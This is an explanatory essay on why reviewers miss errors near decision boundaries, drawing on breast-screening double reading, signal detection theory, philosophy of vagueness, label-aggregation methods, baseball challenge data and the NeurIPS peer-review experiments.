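# Errors in hard and ambiguous decisions, and why review misses them

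## Decisions, boundaries and review: the basic ideas

Organisations that make large numbers of yes-or-no decisions often have a second person check the first person's decision. For example, two radiologists may read the same X-ray, a senior examiner may re-mark an essay, or a programmer may read a colleague's code before it goes into use. Increasingly, one of the two is an AI model, which either makes the first decision or checks a human's. Such a check is called review, and the study of it draws on psychology, statistics, medicine and machine learning. In all these fields, cases that the first person or model is likely to get wrong are also likely to get past the second, for much the same reasons.

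### A mammogram read twice

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) describe an example from Norwegian breast screening in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and score each breast 1 for normal, 2 for probably benign, 3 for intermediate suspicion, 4 for probably malignant or 5 for high suspicion of malignancy. If both give a score of 1, the woman's next invitation comes two years later. If either gives a 2 or higher, the two discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for further tests, bringing in a third colleague if they cannot agree.

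In an invented example, a screening image of a 60-year-old woman's left breast shows a faint shadow, which could be a small tumour or ordinary overlapping tissue. The first radiologist compares it with the images from two years earlier, decides that something similar was there before, and gives a 1. The second radiologist also sees the shadow, wavers between 1 and 2, and gives a 1. Nobody discusses the images, because nobody has raised a doubt. Fourteen months later the woman finds a lump, and a biopsy confirms cancer where the shadow was. Screening services call this an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment.

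Her story illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss review. A case is one item that needs a verdict, here her set of images. The first radiologist is the first decision-maker. The second is the reviewer, the person (or model) who checks the first verdict and can object to it. A score of 2 from the second radiologist would have been an objection, even though reviewers in Norway give their score without seeing the first one. The decision boundary is the line in the evidence at which the correct verdict changes from one option to the other. A large, spiky white mass is far beyond that line, a clear image is far short of it, and the shadow was close to it.

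A wrong verdict can be a false positive or a false negative. A false positive is a yes where the right answer was no, such as the recall of a healthy woman, and a false negative is a no where the right answer was yes. Either kind becomes an undetected error when a reviewer checks the verdict and does not correct it. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) uses "missed cancer" in much this sense, for a cancer visible on an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had reported as normal. The paper separates these from cancers that left no visible sign on the earlier images, which it does not treat as errors by the original readers.

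Adding a third person does not necessarily help. In England, an arbitrator settles disagreements between the two readers. According to the national guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (March 2024), arbitration can only reduce unnecessary recalls and cannot add to the cancers that the readers find. The arbitrator normally sees an image because at least one reader has marked it as abnormal, so the shadow, which nobody had marked, would not normally have reached one.

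### Hard cases and ambiguous cases

Cases near a decision boundary cause trouble for more than one reason. One is difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen competent judge gets a given case wrong. For example, a programmer submits a loop that stops one item too early. The program passes all its tests because none of them depends on the last item in the list, and many competent colleagues would miss the mistake. Yet the code is definitely wrong, and anyone can show this by running the program on the right input. If 40 out of every 100 competent colleagues would approve the loop, the difficulty of the case is 40%.

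In *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019), Ofqual, the regulator of school examinations in England, describes an essay on the cusp between "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". Some examiners give it 7 marks and others give it 8, and it would be hard to argue that either group has made an error. This can be true even when a grade boundary falls between the two marks. A case like this is ambiguous, meaning that the evidence or the standard being applied leaves more than one verdict defensible. Ofqual adds that this does not make every mark legitimate.

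People who build datasets for machine learning make the same distinction. The interview questions for researchers in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cover annotation errors, meaning labels that depart from the written guidelines, separately from ambiguity, meaning items that allow several correct labels because the instructions were under-specified. Difficult and ambiguous items can look identical from outside because, as *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) observes, both confuse the people who label them. But they need different remedies. A better programmer can settle the question about the loop, whereas even a better examiner cannot settle the question about the essay until somebody rewrites the mark scheme. This is why examination boards in England must correct wrong marks on review but should not exchange one legitimate mark for another.

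Misleading cases are those that most competent judges get wrong. In England's guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (November 2024), about 13% of these cancers fall into a group that most readers would not have detected because the changes on the mammogram were so slight. Such a case is not ambiguous about whether cancer was present, since that has a definite answer, but its difficulty is above 50%. Judges tend to agree on misleading cases, so anyone who uses disagreement as a warning sign will get no warning. Taking a majority vote among more judges of the same kind makes the wrong verdict more likely.

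The same case can raise both a difficult question and an ambiguous one. It was difficult to tell whether the woman in the example had cancer, but that question had a definite answer. It is arguably ambiguous whether a careful radiologist was obliged to give her shadow a 2.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is the standard account of why competent people err near a boundary. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces it to Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on sensation. The same small weight feels heavier on some lifts than on others, because the nervous system adds random variation, or noise. An 18-gram weight will therefore sometimes feel heavier than a 20-gram one. Wixted stresses that a person who then picks the wrong weight is not guessing, because the lighter one did feel heavier. This matters for review because a judge can be wrong without having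 felt unsure.

Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, uses a radiologist in place of the person with the weights. Each image leaves the radiologist with a weak or strong suspicion of a tumour. On a graph with the strength of suspicion along the horizontal axis and how often each strength occurs on the vertical axis, healthy patients form a bell curve towards the left, and patients with a tumour form a second bell curve further to the right. The curves overlap because some healthy tissue looks alarming and some tumours look harmless.

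To reach a verdict, the radiologist picks a point on the axis and says yes to everything above it. That point is the criterion, which is how much evidence a judge requires before saying yes or, for a reviewer, before objecting. The decision boundary is part of the task, whereas the judge chooses the criterion and may put it in the wrong place. The criterion cuts each curve in two, giving four outcomes. For patients with a tumour, the verdict is either a hit or a miss (false negative), and for healthy patients it is either a false alarm (false positive) or a correct rejection. Because the curves overlap, no criterion eliminates both kinds of error. Moving it to the left reduces misses but adds false alarms, and moving it to the right does the reverse.

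Sensitivity is something else. It is how well a judge can tell the two kinds of case apart, whatever the judge's leaning, and on the drawing it is the distance between the peaks of the two curves divided by their spread. The usual symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). An investigator who knows the right answers can work out both quantities from the hit rate H (the share of yes-cases to which the judge says yes) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of no-cases to which the judge says yes):

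d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The value c is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the judge says yes readily.

Wixted works through two hypothetical people who try to recognise faces that they have seen before:

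| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 50% |
| Average share correct | 84% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −1 |

A and B are equally able to tell old faces from new ones, but B says "old" on weaker evidence, so A's share of correct answers is ten percentage points higher. B needs a different instruction rather than memory training. Heeger explains that two doctors with equal training can differ in the same way over the same scan if one fears missing a tumour and the other fears needless surgery.

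The term "sensitivity" can mislead, because in medicine it usually means the hit rate alone. Jiang and colleagues use it that way, which makes B the more sensitive of the two. The hit rate alone is nearly useless for judging a reviewer, since a reviewer who objects to every verdict will catch every error. The overturn rate, which is the share of reviewed verdicts that the reviewer changes, is similarly weak evidence. A low rate may mean that the first decision-maker made few mistakes, that the reviewer could not see them, or that the reviewer saw grounds for doubt but thought them too weak for an objection.

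The theory also gives a rough idea of how steeply errors rise near the boundary. Suppose that a judge's criterion sits exactly on the boundary and that the evidence in a case lies on the correct side, at a distance of x standard deviations of the judge's noise. The judge errs when noise pushes the impression across the boundary. If the noise is bell-shaped, this happens about 2% of the time when x is 2, 16% when x is 1, 40% when x is a quarter, and 50% when the evidence lies on the boundary. If the evidence lies on the wrong side, the error rate exceeds 50% and the case is misleading.

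### Three routes to an undetected error

In an invented workload of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 9,000 are easy, and the first decision-maker gets 2% of them wrong. The other 1,000 are hard, and the first decision-maker gets 40% of them wrong. The hard cases are a tenth of the workload but account for 400 of the 580 errors, or 69%. A reviewer would do the most good on these cases, but errors there can go undetected for three reasons: shared difficulty, deference and reduced vigilance.

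Shared difficulty comes from the case itself. Heeger distinguishes internal noise, which arises in the observer's nervous system, from external noise, which is in the image, such as a smudge, a bad spot on the film, or a harmless structure that resembles a tumour. A second reader has different internal noise, and so has a real chance of seeing what the first reader missed by chance, but the external noise is the same for both. Statisticians often assume conditional independence, which means that, for a given case, one judge's failure does not change the other's chance of failing. Two radiologists may well satisfy this condition and still often fail together on faint shadows, because each finds them hard.

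Deference means adopting the first verdict instead of forming one's own. It requires that the reviewer knows the first verdict, which the Norwegian procedure is meant to prevent. It could have happened if the woman had attended a clinic in Scotland, where the second reader starts without the first reader's opinion but may choose to look at it, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023). In England, services can switch on blind reading in their software, but the paperwork that comes with the images may still reveal the first result. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2022) uses the term "alliterative bias" for a second reader's tendency to conform.

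Reviewers may be more likely to defer to a colleague in borderline cases because they have little impression of their own to weigh against the colleague's verdict. A reviewer who sees an obvious tumour has a strong reason to question a colleague's "normal", whereas one who wavers between 1 and 2 may choose 1 just because the colleague did. Deferring is sometimes reasonable, since the colleague may be the better judge. Accepting a verdict or advice that is wrong is called over-reliance, a term researchers use especially for people who work with AI systems.

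Vigilance is sustained readiness to notice something rare, and it can fail even in a skilled reviewer who works alone. English screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women screened, so a reader who gets through the required minimum of 4,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 36 such cancers on average. When targets are this rare, people may search less thoroughly or come to expect a normal result, and so miss a larger share of the targets. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer of someone else's verdicts is in a similar position when the first decision-maker is usually right, as in the invented workload, where 9,420 of the 10,000 verdicts need no correction.

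Lapses of this kind let through errors in easy cases too, but a tired reader can still notice an obvious tumour, while a faint shadow has to be looked for. The difference matters when testing reviewers with seeded cases, which have known answers and are placed among the real ones. Examination boards in England monitor their markers this way. In breast screening, a seeded image with a large, plain tumour would show whether the reader was looking at the screen at all, but would reveal little about whether the same reader would have stopped to examine a faint shadow.

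## Decide what counts as an error in a borderline case

Seeded cases need known answers, and so does any count of errors. In the invented workload, the count of 400 errors among the 1,000 hard cases is right only if each of those cases has a right answer. If 250 of the cases had none, and the organisation stopped counting verdicts on them as errors, the count would fall to about 300 without any change in anyone's work. So whoever sets up a review first has to decide which borderline verdicts can be wrong and who could show it, which depends on why each case is borderline.

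### Three sources of ambiguity

Often the question has a definite answer but the evidence is missing or noisy. The woman with the faint shadow either had a tumour on the day of her mammogram or did not, so a reading of "normal" could be wrong, and a biopsy could show that it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls this a relative borderline case, meaning that it is borderline only relative to a particular method of inquiry. In its example, nobody can tell by eye whether a boy is obese, but his mother can calculate his body mass index and, if that doesn't settle it, try a weight-for-height chart.

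A verdict on a borderline case can be false and still defensible, as "normal" may have been for the shadow. The standard therefore has to specify whether an error is a verdict that later facts contradict, or one that a competent judge would not have reached on the evidence available at the time. A screening service needs the first definition to count the cancers it misses. It needs the second to decide whether to retrain a radiologist, and only fellow radiologists can apply that definition, preferably without knowing what happened to the patient.

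A vague standard causes a different problem. All the evidence about the examination essay is on the page, and no further test will reveal whether the knowledge in it is "clear" or "detailed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an absolute borderline case, meaning one that no possible inquiry could settle. An examiner can still be plainly wrong about other essays under the same mark scheme, and a colleague can show this by pointing to the scheme. But only the body that owns the scheme can settle the borderline essay, and its ruling would add to the standard rather than reveal what it already required. People can also give up too early. Where a snake's tail begins sounds like an unanswerable question, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that anyone can find the place by following the rib cage down.

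Sometimes people agree about the facts and the wording of the rule but disagree about values. For example, two moderators may understand a joke the same way but differ over how much offence a website should tolerate for the sake of free expression. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) notes that some phrases are acceptable in one group and offensive in another. If the website has a policy on such jokes, a verdict can be wrong under that policy, and whoever is responsible for the policy can show that it is. If it has no such policy, a reviewer who reverses the verdict only replaces one moderator's values with another's.

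Even so, a moderator can make a mistake by their own standards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates what each person believes the right label is from how consistently they express that belief. A moderator who always removes a certain insult, but leaves it up once after pressing the wrong button, has made an error. Showing the same moderator the same comment a week later would probably reveal the error.

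### Williamson's argument about vague boundaries

Whether either examiner can be wrong about the borderline essay depends on whether vague words have sharp boundaries. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that they do, and that nobody can know where those boundaries are. This view, called epistemicism, treats vagueness as a kind of ignorance.

A person is a child at one day old and not at 100 years old. If on every day in between the person either is a child or is not, there must be a last day of childhood. Williamson explains our ignorance of the date by a condition on knowledge. A person knows something only if they are right and could not easily have been wrong. Someone who says "this is a child" on the last day of childhood is right, but would have said the same a day later and been wrong, so they were right by luck and did not know. This gives a margin-for-error principle, that a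 person can know someone is a child on a given day only if it is still true the next day.

Dorr (2005) points out in the seminar notes *Williamson on Epistemicism* that the ordinary form of the principle cannot explain ignorance of truths that could not have been otherwise. If 100 grains of sand can make a heap, they can do so in every possible situation, so there is no nearby situation in which the belief is false. Williamson answers that the language could easily have been different. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he considers speakers who use "bald" very slightly differently and so give the word a slightly more demanding standard. "Jack is bald" could then have been false even with Jack's scalp exactly as it is. Native speakers could not notice such a small difference in meaning, so their belief is not safe from error.

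If Williamson is right, there may be a hidden line between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge, and one of the two examiners is wrong. But neither could know which one, and a third examiner who agreed with one of them would have the same margin for error.

A main objection to a hidden cut-off is that speakers could not have put one there. In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) starts from the idea that speakers intend their listeners to recognise what they mean. He imagines eleven apples on a table, from 52 to 92 millimetres across. Someone might ask for "the large apple", meaning the biggest, or for "a few of the large apples", counting several as large. Both requests use "large" correctly, and the speaker seldom has an exact size in mind. Listeners cannot work out a cut-off that the speaker never chose. MacFarlane argues that people in a conversation instead share a set of constraints,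 for example that apples of 85 millimetres count as large and apples of 80 do not. On this view, there is no fact about whether an apple between those sizes is large, so neither examiner has missed anything.

Epistemicists can reply that the boundary depends on how a whole community uses a word, not on what one speaker has in mind. Other critics dispute only the explanation of why we cannot know where the boundary lies. Magidor and Kearns, in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, argue that people can know things even when their beliefs fail Williamson's safety condition. The dispute remains open, but an organisation can set its policy without resolving it. On either view, nobody could show that a 7 or an 8 for this essay is wrong, so an error rate that included such marks would contain errors that nobody could verify.

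### What ten labels reveal

An organisation can look for ambiguity by asking several people to judge the same case independently. Suppose ten people judge whether two online comments are toxic. They split 5 to 5 on the first and all call the second toxic. Somebody who calls the second comment acceptable has probably made a mistake, but either verdict on the first seems defensible. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, also consider either verdict defensible when the split is 6 to 4.

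Ten labels are a small sample, however. If the ten labellers were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such labellers who would say yes runs from about 19% to 81% after a 5–5 split. Even after a 10–0 vote, it extends down to about 69%.

A split also isn't enough to show why people disagree. Suppose the 1,000 hard cases in the workload all have definite answers, and each of ten independent labellers has a 40% chance of getting any given case wrong. Noise alone would split about 200 of the cases 5–5 and produce a wrong majority in about 166 others. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) therefore treats disagreement as a possible sign of error in tasks where only one label can be correct.

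Researchers increasingly treat disagreement between labellers as information, and call it human label variation. Much of this work uses natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) attributes the variation to ambiguity, plausible differences in interpretation and factors specific to the labeller. These labeller-specific factors can be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that labellers of one natural language inference dataset differed in how often they used each label and in whom they tended to agree with, which suggests that the items were not the only source of disagreement.

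In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked labellers for their reasons, to separate reasonable disagreement from error. In a first round, labellers explained each label they gave. In a second, they judged whether each explanation supported its label. For example, given "a man plays guitar on a stage", one labeller might say it follows that he is performing for an audience, because that is what stages are for. Another might say it does not follow, because he could be rehearsing. Both explanations are reasonable, but a labeller who chose "contradiction" after misreading "guitar" as "golf" would have made an error. The researchers also tested automatic ways to find such errors, and the best, GPT-4, did worse than people. Much stronger models have appeared since, but the two-round procedure does not depend on a particular model.

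### The Dawid-Skene method

Many organisations want a single answer from their ten labels. A majority vote gives every labeller equal weight, although some may be careless. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the true answers and the labellers' error rates together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), their original problem was to establish patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applies the method to video clips labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, sets out the steps:

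1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each case from the labels given.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate each labeller's error rates.
3. Estimate the correct labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule is met.

The method keeps a separate error rate for each type of mistake. If a labeller often calls harmless comments toxic but never calls toxic comments acceptable, their "toxic" votes count for little and their "acceptable" votes count for a lot. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when labellers have different patterns of error.

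*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes every case has one hidden true label and counts any departure from that label as a mistake. The method also assumes that, given the true label, each labeller's answer is independent of the others'.

Both assumptions can fail when a minority has good reasons. Suppose ten moderators judge 100 comments under a rule against insults. They all agree that 20 comments are insults and 50 are harmless. The other 30 are sarcastic. Seven moderators think the rule does not cover sarcasm and leave these comments up, while three think it does and remove them. The first step of the method labels the sarcastic comments acceptable, because most moderators did. The second step gives the three dissenters an error rate of 37.5%, because they removed 30 of the 80 comments labelled acceptable, and gives the other seven a rate of zero.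 The third step then makes the majority's verdict on sarcasm practically certain. The method has turned a disagreement about what the rule means into a finding that three moderators are bad at their job. If the organisation dismisses them, the remaining seven will agree on the next batch of sarcastic comments.

The pattern of dissent can expose this problem. If the three moderators had made independent mistakes at a rate of 37.5%, all three would have dissented together on only about 4 of the 80 comments, but they did so on 30. This might mean that they share a reasonable reading of the rule or that they share a misunderstanding, so somebody has to ask them why they decided as they did.

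A later method known as GLAD allows for the difficulty of cases. Its formula for the probability that a labeller is right about a case is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the case is. With α = 2, a labeller is right about 98% of the time when β = 2 and about 60% of the time when β = 0.2, which roughly matches the easy and hard cases in the workload. GLAD would blame the three moderators less, because it could class sarcastic comments as difficult. But it would still look for one true label, so it cannot represent a case that has two defensible ones.

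### Errors in the reference labels

The answers that an organisation treats as correct, its reference labels, can also be wrong, whether they come from a vote, a statistical method or some other source. For *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) collected film and product reviews that several classifiers had all labelled positive when the reference label was negative, or the reverse. Four people examined 60 of these texts from each of three datasets and decided whether the model or the reference label was wrong. The reference label was wrong for about 33% of the product reviews and 16% of the reviews in one of the film datasets. The models' own errors on product reviews occurred mainly because the reviews were ambivalent, as when a customer calls a product expensive but better than soap.

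These percentages apply only to texts on which every classifier disagreed with the reference label, and wrong labels are likely to be more common among those texts. The product labels came from customers' star ratings, so some "wrong" labels may come from customers who wrote a complaint but still gave four stars. The same problem arises in review when a reviewer objects to a verdict that matches the reference label. The organisation may record the objection as a false alarm even if the label is wrong.

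### How often errors happen and how much they cost

People err most often near the boundary, but those errors may be minor or serious. A borrower comparing two loans that differ by £12 in total cost may well pick the worse one, and will then lose £12. The boundary here is the point at which the loans are equally good, so a wrong choice near it cannot cost much. With a mammogram, closeness to the boundary depends on how clearly the tumour shows on the image, and a barely visible tumour may be as dangerous as an obvious one.

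Kang and Mussmann propose a measure for cases of the first sort, in which borderline errors matter less. They turn the labellers' votes into a cost:

cost of an error = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

An error counts as 2.40 if the labellers voted 10–0, 0.34 if they voted 6–4 and nothing if they voted 5–5. A classifier's "normalized excess cost" is the total for the cases it gets wrong, divided by the total for all cases. A simple model for detecting toxic comments got 5.3% of its verdicts wrong, but its normalized excess cost was only 1.8%, because most of its errors were on comments that had divided the labellers.

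The choice of measure can change where an organisation sends its reviewers. Suppose labellers vote 10–0 on every easy case and 6–4 on every hard one, and the majority is always right. The hard cases produce 69% of the errors but, by this formula, only 24% of the cost. If every error does equal harm, as with missed tumours of equal danger, the hard cases also produce 69% of the cost. Kang and Mussmann recognise that costs sometimes come from outside the labels. In fraud detection, for example, missing a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, however suspicious it looked.

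Even when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a woman has a tumour, two decisions can be equally reasonable before anyone knows that answer. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 10%, and missing a cancer is nine times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. If an unnecessary recall does 1 unit of harm, recalling the woman does 0.9 units of expected harm (a 90% chance of 1 unit), and so does sending her home (a 10% chance of 9 units). A second radiologist who studies the same image and is just as unsure cannot lower the expected harm, but new evidence that settled the question would prevent 0.9 units of harm on average.

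### Choices for whoever writes the standard

An organisation can make a vague standard more precise. An examination board, for example, could define "detailed knowledge" as at least three accurate facts with dates. Any examiner could then show that an essay with only two such facts had wrongly received an 8. However, a candidate who explains two facts brilliantly may lose the mark. Nobody can establish where the line really was, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a more precise definition by its simplicity, its usefulness and how far it preserves existing usage.

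A sharp rule does not remove measurement noise. One of Kang and Mussmann's datasets uses an American guideline that sets the threshold for high blood pressure at a systolic reading of 130. A patient who measures 131 today may measure 128 tomorrow. But this uncertainty is about a definite fact, so a clinic can reduce it by taking more readings.

Where evidence is missing, the standard can allow a verdict of "cannot decide", which a model can also give by abstaining. This helps only if the verdict leads to something useful, such as a further test or a discussion like the one that follows a score of 2 in Norwegian breast screening. It also replaces one boundary with two, since judges must separate "yes" from "cannot decide" and "cannot decide" from "no". MacFarlane makes a similar point about theories of vagueness that add a middle category between true and false. Mistakes at the new boundaries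 will usually be less serious, because confusing "yes" with "cannot decide" often leads only to a second look. But if nobody has time for that look, an undecided case may in effect become a "no".

For disagreements about values, an organisation can record the distribution of verdicts instead of the majority verdict. *Rethinking Ground Truth* describes two ways to do this: soft labels, which would store the sarcastic comments as 30% "remove", and disaggregated labels, which keep each person's verdict separately. Either would preserve the three moderators' objection. Either would also help readers interpret an overturn rate, since a reviewer who reverses a verdict on a 7–3 case may only have replaced one defensible answer with another. Collecting ten labels for all 10,000 cases would take 100,000 judgements, so most organisations could do this only for a sample, and the result would depend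 on whom they asked. Each comment must still either stay up or come down, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide what share of votes is enough to remove it.

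## Estimate how often people err near the boundary

Once an organisation has decided what counts as an error, it can estimate how often its first decision-makers err at each distance from the decision boundary. This is more useful than an overall average, which is a poor guide when error rates differ widely between easy and hard cases. In the invented workload, 5.8% of all verdicts are wrong, but the error rate is 2% for easy cases and 40% for hard ones.

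### The error curve

A postal clerk without scales has to judge by hand whether each parcel weighs more than 2 kilograms. The clerk's impression of a parcel is its true weight plus a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. If a parcel is over the limit by a distance d, the clerk wrongly passes it whenever the random error is negative and larger than d. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the probability of this is

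P(error) = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The same formula covers parcels that are under the limit by d, because the bell curve is symmetrical. For a clerk whose s is 200 grams, it gives these error rates:

| Distance from the limit | Distance in units of s | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 0 | 50% |
| 100 g | 0.5 | 31% |
| 200 g | 1 | 16% |
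| 400 g | 2 | 2.3% |

The total number of errors also depends on how many cases lie near the boundary. If parcels of every weight are equally common, 79% of the clerk's errors will involve parcels within 200 grams of the limit, and 98% within 400 grams. Halving s would then halve the number of errors. But if postage jumps at 2 kilograms, customers will pack parcels to just under the limit, and the same clerk will make many more mistakes.

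The formula assumes, among other things, that the clerk's criterion sits exactly on the limit. A clerk who hates arguing with customers may say "over" only when a parcel feels at least 100 grams too heavy. That clerk will misjudge half of the parcels that are 100 grams over the limit, but only 16% of those 100 grams under it.

The formula also leaves out lapses, such as ticking the wrong box. A clerk who does this once in a hundred parcels will make mistakes even with 10-kilogram parcels, for which the formula gives an error rate of almost zero. Errors in very easy cases are therefore more likely to be lapses than misjudgements, and reducing s will not prevent them.

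The hardest assumption to meet is that somebody can measure d. Parcels can be weighed, but essays and mammograms have no agreed scale of distance from the boundary. Investigators may instead use other judges' average score or the share of judges who disagreed. These substitutes work badly for misleading cases, where most judges are on the wrong side.

### Time and accuracy

The error curve treats a judgement as a single impression, although people can often take a longer look. Drift-diffusion models, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, also account for how long a judgement takes. In the simplest version, a judge keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence from the case moves the total towards the correct answer at an average rate v, called the drift, while noise moves it randomly up and down. The judge says yes when the total reaches +A and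 no when it reaches −A. Cases near the decision boundary provide weak evidence, so their drift is small.

If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^(2Av))

average time = (A/v) × tanh(Av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a standard function on scientific calculators. A drift of 2 for easy cases and 0.2 for hard ones roughly reproduces the error rates in the workload when A is 1:

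| | Easy case (v = 2) | Hard case (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, A = 1 | 1.8% | 40% |
| Average time, A = 1 | 0.5 units | 1.0 units |
| Error rate, A = 2 | 0.03% | 31% |
| Average time, A = 2 | 1.0 units | 3.8 units |

A judge who doubles A to be more cautious takes twice as long as before on easy cases and makes almost no errors in them. On hard cases, the judge takes nearly four times as long as before and still gets 31% of the verdicts wrong. An hourly quota lowers A, which increases errors in both kinds of case.

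Extra time helps only if it brings more evidence. A radiologist who keeps looking at the same image can average out some internal noise, but a harmless structure that resembles a tumour will still resemble one. Ratcliff's full model allows for this by letting the drift vary between cases of the same kind, so it sometimes points towards the wrong answer. A more cautious judge is more likely to get those cases wrong. Researchers have mostly fitted such models to decisions that take a second or two, so the times above illustrate the model and aren't meant to predict times for work that takes minutes or hours.

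### Umpires at the edge of the strike zone

Baseball provides a rare field test because cameras measure how far each pitch is from the edge of the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the zone and a ball if it missed. According to Baseball Prospectus, umpires nearly always get the clearest pitches right, but a substantial share of pitches pass close to the edge.

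In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied three groups of professional decision-makers, including baseball umpires. In slides from 2015, Chen and colleagues classed a pitch as ambiguous if it passed within 1.5 inches of the edge of the strike zone, and as obvious if it passed within 3 inches of the centre or at least 6 inches from the edge. The pitch's location and trajectory and the state of the game accounted for 89% of the variation in calls on obvious pitches, but only 32% on ambiguous ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because pitches in a narrow band differ less in location. The rest is consistent with many close calls being due to noise.

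Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge a call by tapping their cap or helmet. The Automated Ball-Strike system then uses camera measurements to rule on the pitch. Associated Press' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball's best* (2026) describes a called strike that missed the zone by 1.1 inches. The batter challenged it and walked to first base. His team was ahead 2–1 at the time, and the walk began an eight-run rally in a 17–2 win.

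*MLB's robot-assisted strike zone is exposing umpire errors in real time* (Jacobs, 2026) describes another game, in which players made eight challenges and won six. The two challenged pitches that the umpire called correctly were each 0.1 inch from the edge, while one that he got wrong was 2.7 inches out. If we assume that an umpire's s is 1.5 inches, he would make the wrong call on 47% of pitches 0.1 inch from the edge, 23% at 1.1 inches and 4% at 2.7 inches.

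Players made 10,557 challenges over the full season and won 5,686 (54%), according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players choose which calls to challenge, so 54% is not the error rate for all calls. Three weeks into the season, players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. At a 54% success rate, those challenges would have exposed errors in about 1.4% of all calls. The true error rate must be higher unless players challenged every wrong call, and a team that loses two challenges cannot make another.

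Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) attributes the gap to the catcher's stationary view from behind the plate, which would give catchers a smaller s. Catchers may also have a stricter criterion for objecting, since CBS Sports says batters sometimes challenge out of frustration.

### Two committees for the same paper

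Most organisations can't check their decisions against a known right answer, but they can give the same case to two sets of judges. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they split on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

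Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers without telling the committees. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%), whereas random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. If every paper had one right verdict, one committee was wrong in each disagreement, so at least 203 of the 1,764 verdicts (11.5%) were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because both committees may have been wrong on some papers where they agreed.

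Many of the papers were borderline. The area chairs, who recommended the decisions, had marked some that the conference could move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues excluded splits that such a move would have resolved, the rate fell from 23% to 16%, so the chairs' doubts accounted for only about 60 of the 203 splits. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts, so agreement within a committee did not guarantee that a case was easy.

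Moving the boundary also changes the error rate. If the conference had accepted only the papers that the committees recommended for talks, about 3% of the total, the committees would have disagreed on 5.8% of papers, but one committee would have rejected 89% of the papers that the other accepted. An organisation that makes few positive decisions should therefore check how reliable those decisions are, because many easy rejections can keep the overall disagreement rate low even when the acceptances are unreliable.

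Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014 to estimate where the inconsistency came from. They treated each score as the sum of a quality on which reviewers agree, the reviewer's general leniency, and an opinion particular to that reviewer and paper. After they removed leniency, shared quality and individual opinion each explained about half of the variation. If we treat individual opinion as noise, s for one reviewer is about as large as the standard deviation of quality among the papers. A paper one standard deviation above the acceptance line would then get a score below the line from a single reviewer 16% of the time. Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers would reduce this to about 4%.

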